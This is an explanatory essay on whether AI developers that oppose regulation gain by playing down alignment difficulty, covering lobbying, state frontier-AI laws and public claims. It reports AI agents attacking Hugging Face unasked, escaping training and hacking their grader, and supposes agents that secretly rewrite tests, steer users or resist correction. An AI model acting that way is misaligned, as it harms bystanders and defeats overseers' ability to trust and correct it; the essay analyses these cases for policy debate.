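# The incentive of AI developers who oppose regulation to play down alignment difficulty

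## Alignment difficulty and the search for a neutral comparison

In artificial intelligence (AI), alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is highly capable and nobody is watching it. Alignment difficulty is how much effort, time and new science that takes, and how likely it is to fail without them. Nobody has an agreed way to measure it, so outsiders rely heavily on the judgement of the companies that build AI, and those companies disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI, which say that they exist in part to make AI safe, have warned of serious danger. The heads of Meta and Nvidia, companies that never claimed such a purpose, sound much less worried and oppose an industry-wide slowdown. How well Meta and Nvidia can serve as a neutral check on the more worried companies depends on what the two gain when people think alignment is easy.

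### What an alignment failure looks like

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists what went wrong. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system scoring their performance. The agents were pursuing something other than what OpenAI wanted. This did not come from a lack of skill, and on this account no criminal had told them to do it.

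Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and he tells the story to argue for slower development, so his framing of it deserves some caution. He admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents, and that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he forecasts that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that are equally misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

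Some dangers from AI are not failures of alignment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates two routes by which AI might lead to human extinction. In the first, people misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen, or cause an accident with it. In the second, the system pursues goals that conflict with human interests. Alignment difficulty mainly concerns the second route, since a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may be doing exactly what its user asked.

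Swoboda and colleagues also explain why many researchers expect the problem of goals to be hard. People struggle to specify what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Intermediate goals such as staying switched on and gathering resources help a system achieve whatever final goal it has, so a system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to resist correction. If AI systems can also improve themselves, they may outthink the people trying to correct them. The OpenAI incident illustrates the first step of this argument. It is much less relevant to the last step, which concerns systems far more capable than those agents, and a sceptic can accept the first step and reject the rest.

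Executives can warn about losing control of AI, or offer reassurance about cyberattacks or jobs, without making a claim about how difficult alignment is. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Someone could hold that view and still think alignment is fairly easy.

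### Two claims that people run together

Public arguments about alignment difficulty usually turn on one of two claims:

- Claim A: advanced AI is dangerous unless alignment gets special effort.
- Claim B: developers can solve alignment while they go on building.

"Special effort" means effort beyond what a company would make anyway to sell a working product. Claim A sets a lower limit on alignment difficulty, and claim B sets an upper limit.

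Amodei holds both claims. His forecast about the botnet is an instance of claim A. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) comes close to stating claim B. He writes, "I believe it is possible to build AI safely", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, but his version of claim B has the condition that building go on more slowly than it does now. In the earlier essay, he argued that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

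Other people accept claim A and reject claim B. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered Amodei's November proposals by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good work will make AI turn out well. Mowshowitz considers even the standard of care that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

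Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia dispute claim A, or at least the word "special" in it, because they think market pressure and each company's own caution will supply the effort. Rejecting claim A almost commits a person to claim B, since nobody has a reason to stop building if ordinary product work solves the problem. So Anthropic and Meta agree about claim B, although their chief executives disagree about claim A. But we should expect builders of every kind to accept claim B whatever the evidence, because a company that rejected it and kept building would be admitting to recklessness. If comparing builders can teach outsiders anything, it is more likely to be about claim A, on which builders differ.

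Some critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of AI, and others accuse it of underrating the danger. Both could be right once the claims are separated, because the first charge is about claim A and the second is mostly about claim B. Anthropic's reason for existing depends on AI being dangerous if handled carelessly, and its decision to build AI makes sense only if careful developers can manage that danger.

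### Safety-focused labs and other developers

A safety-focused lab is a developer that says it was founded partly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) notes that it has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading AI companies. Amodei says that he and his colleagues believed a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's AI. It would publish its safety methods and argue for sensible rules, and competition for staff and customers would push other developers to copy its better practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also concedes that the strategy works best when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading the field speeds it up.

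OpenAI belongs in the same group. It began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders said they wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity as a whole. Altman and Brockman now write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human ability) than build it in a way that gives up human control.

A developer without a safety mission is a company that builds AI models but does not say it exists to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Examples are Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising on its social networks; Mistral, a French AI company; and Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI developers use and also releases its own models.

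These labels describe what a company says it supports and are a poor guide to its conduct. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a safety-focused lab. Zuckerberg said Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, in a statement covered in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

Some companies fit neither description well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI), helped found OpenAI and quickly backed Amodei's September proposal for a slower pace. Yet Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that in November Musk was boasting about SpaceX's own superintelligence plans. Google DeepMind is also a mixed case. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis called in 2023 for an international body on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and has kept asking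 for government involvement. But Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a search and advertising business that was not founded to make AI safe. Anyone who sorts developers into two groups has to decide where to put these companies, and the decision could change the result.

There is disagreement inside companies too. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes him listing alignment among the "extremely urgent areas" for progress and asking the whole industry to leave its "default path". His position is close to claim A, but Meta's chief executive had argued two months earlier that ordinary incentives were enough, so the company may not have a single view about alignment.

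A developer can also lack a safety mission without opposing regulation. Microsoft is an old software company that was not founded with such a mission, but its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said around the start of December 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, quotes the remark.

By then Anthropic was asking for a law that would let government block the training or release of a model. OpenAI had pushed for mandatory national safety requirements in September, but by then it was proposing capability limits that rest on agreement among the labs and give governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in September Zuckerberg and Huang both rejected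 an industry-wide slowdown, and that Huang also rejected new laws. None of these proposals had led to a new law by the beginning of December.

### The comparison argument

Outsiders have an obvious reason to discount what a safety-focused lab says about alignment. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, his company was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to suit the firms they regulate. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei "has to take this position" that careful work makes the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's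 strategy.

A broader version of this suspicion holds that talk of AI catastrophe as a whole is a kind of marketing that attracts investment and lets technology companies pose as responsible. Swoboda and colleagues are not persuaded. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry more simply. They also point out that many academics and others with no company to promote signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk. This is a fair reply to the claim that the whole worry is a sales pitch, but it does not settle whether a particular company slants what it says. A reader who wants to know how far to trust Anthropic still needs a way to check.

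The comparison argument offers one. In its simple form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety-focused lab's claims about alignment difficulty may serve its strategy.
2. A developer without a safety mission lacks that motive.
3. So that developer's view shows what an unmotivated builder believes.

By this reasoning, if such a developer thinks alignment is easy, the safety-focused labs have probably been exaggerating the difficulty, and if it thinks alignment is hard, they probably have not. The reasoning is attractive because people who build large models know things about them that most outside academics cannot, and a builder with nothing at stake would be a very useful witness.

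The argument treats developers without a safety mission as a comparison group that people assume is free of the influence under study. This approach works well in other cases, such as when someone who suspects that a drug company's consultants overrate its drug asks doctors the company does not pay.

The objection is that a developer without one motive may still have others. Asking other doctors is a poor check if they work for the maker of a rival drug, even if they are perfectly honest. Premise 2 is only that Meta or Nvidia has no safety mission to justify. The conclusion depends on the much stronger assumption that the developer's opinion of alignment would have been the same whatever it meant for the business. A developer that opposes regulation does not obviously meet that standard, because it benefits when lawmakers think that the danger is small and that the companies warning of it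 are serving themselves.

Zuckerberg and Huang may sincerely believe what they say, and none of this makes them dishonest. They would be playing down alignment difficulty only if they described it as smaller than their own evidence supports. But their companies have something at stake. Nvidia, to which Huang returned as chief executive in November 2026 less than two weeks after resigning, has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups that buy its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). A law that slowed AI development could reduce both Nvidia's sales and the value of those investments.

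## How saying that alignment is easy can pay

A developer that opposes regulation earns nothing directly when its chief executive says that alignment is easy. Any gain arrives through a chain of four steps:

1. Voters and lawmakers come to believe that alignment is less difficult.
2. Fewer of them support binding rules for AI developers.
3. Such rules become less likely to pass, or pass in a weaker form.
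4. The developer escapes some or all of what the rules would have cost it.

Any step in this chain can fail. But giving an interview takes a chief executive very little effort, so even a small gain at the end could make it worthwhile.

### From perceived difficulty to support for rules

Among ordinary voters this link looks weak. Many of them want rules. In a CNBC survey summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted development to continue. But people have many reasons to be wary of AI, and hearing that alignment is easy would not address some of them, such as worries about data centres raising electricity bills. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial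 races in which Democrats ran advertisements about "tech accountability". The most common theme tied the companies and their data centres to living costs or to corruption in Washington.

The link is probably stronger for laws about catastrophic risk, since their sponsors cite the kind of danger that misaligned AI might pose. But the risk of people misusing AI can also justify these laws. The text of the law in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most powerful models) will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. That definition covers both misuse and misalignment, so a lawmaker could believe everything Meta says about alignment and still vote for SB 53.

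### From support to a law

Popular rules often fail to become law. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, another campaign group's analysis, reports that roughly 80% of Americans support AI safety and data security rules, even if the rules slow development. President Trump nonetheless signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If rules with that much support can still fail, a developer gains little by persuading a few more voters to stop supporting them.

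Developers who oppose regulation may need to persuade only a few well-placed people. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, so, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) points out, a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than supporters can pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, the main election group favouring light regulation, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". So 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. If a large AI company says that alignment is manageable, that might give a hesitant senator a respectable reason to vote no. It makes no difference if the senator would have voted no anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened.

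Opponents have had less success in some states. Illinois' governor signed SB 315, a frontier safety law, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a company can also profit from a bill that passes in a weaker form. California legislators weakened SB 53 in ways that didn't require anyone to think alignment is easy. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and gave developers with revenue under $500 million a lighter reporting duty.

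### What the rules cost

The American state laws are fairly cheap for the companies they cover. They apply to frontier models, which the California and Illinois laws define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed this threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A developer cannot avoid the laws by moving its offices, since they apply to anyone whose models people in those states can use.

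The strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is much the same. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other two laws does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the earliest start for the audits. Under the Illinois law, plans must also cover risks from models that a developer uses only inside the company, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so the law applies to alignment failures that happen before any customer sees the model.

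California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois can add up to $1,000 a day when a developer fails to file a required disclosure or to correct false information in it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. For the smallest company in the top bracket, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawyers and auditors cost money too, but a company the size of Meta seems unlikely to play down the difficulty of alignment to avoid these expenses.

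The European Union's AI Act has more force. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the supplier must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a supplier up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $200 billion in revenue could owe up to $6 billion. But because the Act is already law, saying that alignment is easy can now influence only how the Commission enforces it and whether politicians amend it.

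By far the largest costs would come from rules that no legislature has passed, such as one letting the government block training or release, which Anthropic has requested. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips and staff loses a great deal if a government holds back its best model for six months. Such rules also depend more than any others on legislators believing that alignment is difficult. A legislature might ask for a safety plan as a precaution, but it would be very unlikely to halt the training of a system that most of its members thought was easy to control.

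### How the cost depends on the business

An open-weight developer such as Mistral publishes its models' trained parameters, so it cannot recall a model after release. Users can retrain their copies and remove the safeguards. Such a developer can publish a safety plan as easily as any other. But if a law required it to switch off or repair a dangerous model, or held it responsible for altered copies, the only sure way to comply would be to stop publishing powerful models. The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Alignment difficulty also affects whether publishing a model is sensible at all, because nobody can reliably fix a flaw found after the model has spread. A developer whose business depends on open release therefore has an unusually large stake in the belief that such flaws are rare or mild.

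Safety rules would affect Nvidia mostly indirectly. Disclosure and audit duties barely affect a company that earns its money by selling chips, but a slowdown in training would reduce its customers' orders. Safety testing also runs on chips, so it might offset some of that loss. The rules that limit Nvidia's sales most directly are export controls, which restrict the countries that may buy its products. Its federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 covered export controls, along with trade, energy and workforce policy, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The argument for export controls rests largely on rivalry with China, so persuading people that alignment is easy would do little to help Nvidia loosen them.

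The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in start-ups. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, explained its position in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, which is part of a podcast network the firm owns. He wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI and to leave its development unregulated. His biggest worry about frontier safety bills is that they assume only five to fifteen companies will ever build the most powerful models, while a16z wants to fund small teams that join them. The $500 million threshold exempts nearly every start-up at first, so the burden would fall on the firm's future successes and is hard to estimate. Perault's preferred policy is also easier to defend if alignment is easy. When models reliably do what people ask, a law against harmful use applies to whoever asked for the harm, but it helps much less when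 a model does something nobody asked for.

A large closed developer, which keeps its models on its own servers, can usually handle regulatory paperwork best because it already employs lawyers and security staff. It can also withdraw or repair a model after release. Some critics think such companies would even benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals more. Delay would hurt them most, particularly if competitors in other countries kept going.

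### An invented example

Suppose a proposed rule would cost a company $500 million a year. The company expects the rule to have a 40% chance of passing, and a public campaign would cut that to 30%. The numbers are made up. On average, the campaign saves the company:

(0.40 − 0.30) × $500 million = $50 million a year

Now suppose that donations and arguments about jobs account for nine of those ten percentage points, and reassurance about alignment for only one. The reassurance is still worth $5 million a year, far more than a few interviews cost. If the rule cost only $5 million a year, which may be closer to the cost of a disclosure law, the whole campaign would be worth $500,000 and would probably cost more than that to run. So the incentive is strong only when the rule is expensive, as a licensing system or an enforced slowdown might be.

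The arithmetic also leaves out other companies. If ten developers faced the same rule, each would save $50 million on average whoever paid for the campaign, so each would prefer that the other nine pay. This gives them a reason to pool money in a shared political fund. The problem is smaller for public statements, which one executive can make alone at little cost.

An event study could, in principle, replace the invented $500 million with a real figure. Economists would compare a company's share price with the rest of the market in the days around news such as a governor signing a bill. This would be difficult for AI safety rules because Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz are privately held, a $1 million fine is too small to show up in the share price of Meta or Nvidia, and investors usually expect a signature before it comes. The cost differences described above rest on reasoning about how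 each business makes money, not on measured share-price reactions.

### What the two sides have spent

According to Issue One, Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, its highest total ever, and Nvidia spent $4.95 million, nearly eight times as much as in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz spent about $2.7 million in the first nine months of 2025, based on the sum of quarterly figures in Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) and its October report. Anthropic, which wants stricter rules, spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

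The gap between Nvidia and Anthropic was narrower in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million and Anthropic $2.11 million, although Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) warns that the two companies use different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These totals cover everything a company lobbies about. Meta is also concerned about child safety laws, and Anthropic also lobbied on export controls, so the totals don't show how much was spent on fighting or promoting alignment rules.

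Election groups give a somewhat clearer picture because they formed around AI policy. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports how much the two main networks raised, NDTV Profit gives their total spending on the midterms, and UA.News repeats CNBC's tally of official filings up to 20 October.

| | Lighter rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
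| Main network | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million (its own count) |
| Spending in filings to 20 October 2026 | about $34 million | about $39 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The table does not support the claim by the head of one AI safety group, quoted in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. But the table leaves out Meta, which pledged $65 million to four other political groups and took back $25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Adding the remaining $40 million would put the opponents of strict rules ahead. In California, a committee funded mostly by Meta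 and Google spent $17 million backing moderate Democrats in state races, Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) reports, though the committee says it promotes no particular issue.

The donors do not divide neatly by company either. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, a safety-focused lab, paid for much of the campaign against strict rules by giving Leading the Future $25 million. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic supplied half of the money Public First's non-profit arm had raised, but forbade it to spend those donations on elections.

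It is unclear what the money achieved. Leading the Future could claim that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed for Congress won, but many ran in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary by four percentage points even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The campaign against Bores was about a candidate, so it may not have persuaded anyone that alignment is easy.

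### Pressures in the other direction

A company that opposes regulation can also lose by being wrong about alignment, as Zuckerberg himself argues. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as writing that "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them" and that any lab which neglects alignment will fall behind. This gives Meta a good reason to work on alignment but a much weaker reason to tell the public that the work is difficult, because customers who want reliable agents also like to hear that the agents are reliable.

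Customers may also push companies towards only some kinds of alignment work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and asked what the companies stood to gain from each type of research. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique but also made the model more helpful, so the market rewards it. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, and did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to study them. Two years later, a large group of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

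Legal liability gives companies a more direct reason to be careful about what they say. If an AI agent causes serious harm, a confident statement that alignment was under control could help the people suing its developer. Such lawsuits can be expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars over claims, unrelated to AI, that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The Illinois law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith and doesn't let private citizens sue under it. Companies would have even less reason to be careful if legislatures protected developers from lawsuits, as one bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed for developers of frontier models.

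Staff can exert pressure too. Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to help companies hire the best researchers. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. But OpenAI attracts people who care about safety, and engineers at Nvidia may be less likely to object to the same donation.

Investors have their own reason to fear a disaster. Perault says that an Andreessen Horowitz fund lasts ten years, and that the firm would miss its returns if AI boomed and the market then collapsed because of the harm AI had done. Such an investor has good reason to find out privately how hard alignment is, whatever it says in public.

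Finally, a company might hesitate to describe its AI as harmless because danger suggests power, which attracts customers. This probably does little to offset the incentive to play down alignment difficulty. Customers would most like a model that is both very powerful and obedient, and a company can advertise one without mentioning how hard it was to make it obey.

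## What developers opposing regulation have said about alignment

Opponents of regulation may have an incentive to play down alignment difficulty, but only their statements can show whether they have done so, and they say less about alignment than one might expect. In August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 1047, a safety bill that was earlier and more demanding than SB 53. The firm objected that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment, weaken America's lead in technology and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. All of these objections are compatible with thinking that alignment is extremely hard.

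Critics called the firm's campaign dishonest, but they mostly objected to how it described the bill. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely points out that the firm said SB 1047 would make developers prove that nobody could use their models for certain dangerous purposes. The bill required only "reasonable assurance", and legislators later weakened that requirement. Misdescribing a bill is a serious fault, but it isn't the same as playing down alignment difficulty. Opposition to SB 1047 also came from developers with a safety mission. The Nation (2024) reported in August that no major AI company supported the bill, although Meta and Google opposed it with unusual force.

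The statements that bear on alignment take five main forms. Claim A is that alignment needs special effort, and claim B is that developers can solve it as they build AI systems.

| What the speaker said | Who and when | What they opposed | Claim at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers have solved the opacity of models | Andreessen Horowitz, late 2023 | Licensing and limits on open models | A and B |
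| The market will make AI aligned | Mark Zuckerberg, September 2026 | An industry-wide slowdown | A |
| AI has no chance of ending the world by 2030 | Jensen Huang, September 2026 | A slowdown and new AI laws | A |
| A different design will be safe | Yann LeCun, 2023 | Regulation of AI research | Mainly B |
| Open models improve safety | Nvidia, Meta and others, July 2026 | Restrictions on open models | Mainly B |

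### "It is solved"

In November 2023, shortly after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, Andreessen Horowitz sent him an open letter. The signatories told him that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can follow how a model reaches its conclusions.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reproduces the sentence. The page is from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, so the page is not a neutral source on Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories it lists include Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta; John Carmack, a programmer who runs an AI start-up; and the economist Tyler Cowen.

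The firm made the same claim to a House of Lords committee studying large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The committee had asked for evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. On 6 December, Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim at a private US Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) told senators that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem". Other speakers at the forum included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

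These three submissions appear to reuse one text rather than offer three separate judgements. The firm's evidence to the Lords, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, shares long passages with Casado's Senate statement, with "U.K." in place of "U.S." in most of them. One passage still says that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

The sentence mattered to Casado's argument against limits on open-source AI because he relied on a comparison that works only if the black-box problem is solved. He compared publishing a model to publishing ordinary software, where thousands of volunteers read each line and find the flaws, and he thought this scrutiny was good enough to make "overbearing regulations unnecessary". But a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and a volunteer can't read those numbers as a programmer reads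 code. If models are opaque, publishing one lets people test it but doesn't let them inspect its reasoning.

Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside models, rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, called it "massively against the scientific consensus", according to Lovely. *If Anyone Builds It* reports him saying that the claim went beyond reasonable misinterpretation and that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false.

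Two of the people responsible, Carmack and Casado, admitted that the statement was wrong. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, though he added that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado made his admission when people pressed him. Both accounts of his retraction come from critics of the firm, but they agree with each other. Lovely adds that months afterwards Casado still had the claim pinned on his Twitter page, and that neither he nor the firm answered a request for comment. If Anyone Builds It reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

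Interpretability has made progress, but not nearly enough to make the claim true. If Anyone Builds It describes a demonstration from late 2024 by Transluce, an independent research lab. Many models at the time said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of a small model, and had used another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, parts associated with dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks became active. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly.

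The debugging was impressive, but an ingenious team needed a long time to fix one arithmetic mistake in one small model. A programmer could have found the same bug in a five-line program almost immediately. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it needs to be, a range so wide that it mostly reflects their pessimism.

People who are more optimistic about AI also say that the problem remains open. In April 2025 Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by Chicago Booth, that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He also recalled that for decades most people thought it impossible to see inside these systems, until researchers such as Chris Olah began studying their inner workings systematically. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the position as "we don't know much" about how AIs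 think. Nanda thinks it is lucky that many models work through problems in written English before they answer, because developers can learn something by reading that text. He warns that developers could easily lose this advantage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still reported in September that the makers of the leading models could not fully control them because they did not fully understand them.

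Opacity is distinct from alignment difficulty, since a developer who could read a model's reasoning might find a bad goal and still not know how to replace it with a good one. But the developer could check far more easily whether training had worked, so the claim implied that alignment was less dangerous and more solvable than the evidence suggested.

This is the clearest case of playing down among the statements considered here. The firm told two governments that a problem was solved when specialists working on it said the opposite, and the error favoured the policy it wanted. Playing down in this sense doesn't require a deliberate lie. Carmack's excuse and the stray "America" both suggest that people signed and reused the text without much thought. A careless author can make mistakes in either direction, but a mistake that helps the author's side is less likely to be caught before the text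 goes out.

How much this episode reveals about developers is less clear. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor and doesn't train leading models itself. LeCun worked for a large developer, but his signature may show no more than Carmack's. Casado's later argument against people worried about AI doesn't depend on the false claim. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) complain that "doomerism" took over the discussion of AI and that people wrongly treated open-source models like nuclear weapons.

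### "The market will supply it"

Zuckerberg's argument is much better than Casado's. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that on 15 September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Zuckerberg wrote on X that labs have a "strong natural incentive" to align their models because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. He added that trust and alignment are becoming "the most important capabilities" that distinguish one model from another, according to a report by the investors' site Stocktwits carried by Asianet Newsable.

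He disputed only the word "special" in claim A. He did not say that alignment was easy. A person could think it very hard and still expect competition to lead companies to fund the work, as it does with very difficult work on computer chips.

The first step of the argument has some support. Axios notes that OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" when releasing it in early September. OpenAI evidently thinks alignment helps sell its models. Anthropic's "Race to the Top" also relies partly on customers, so the idea isn't limited to companies that oppose regulation.

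Customers' demand for obedient agents does not guarantee that companies will fix dangerous misalignment, because customers can only punish failures they notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the system scoring their work. Suppose a company buys a coding agent with the same habit and asks it to make a program pass a set of tests, and the agent quietly rewrites the tests. The customer sees that the tests pass and may well prefer this agent to an honest one that reports failure. Until somebody discovers what the agent did, customers are rewarding the wrong behaviour. A shopping agent that steers its user towards a slightly worse product would be even harder to catch, because the user never sees the purchase that a better agent would have made.

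The people harmed may not be customers. Hugging Face was a bystander, and the agents that attacked it had escaped from a training environment, so no customer had chosen to use them. An agent can also please its user by harming someone else, for example by breaking into a seller's website to get a concert ticket the user asked for.

Economists call harm of this kind an externality. Suppose a flaw in an agent costs its customers $2 million a year and everyone else $100 million a year, and the developer could remove it for $10 million a year. Customers would pay at most $2 million a year for the repair, so a developer that listened only to them would leave the flaw in place, even though the repair would save society $102 million a year.

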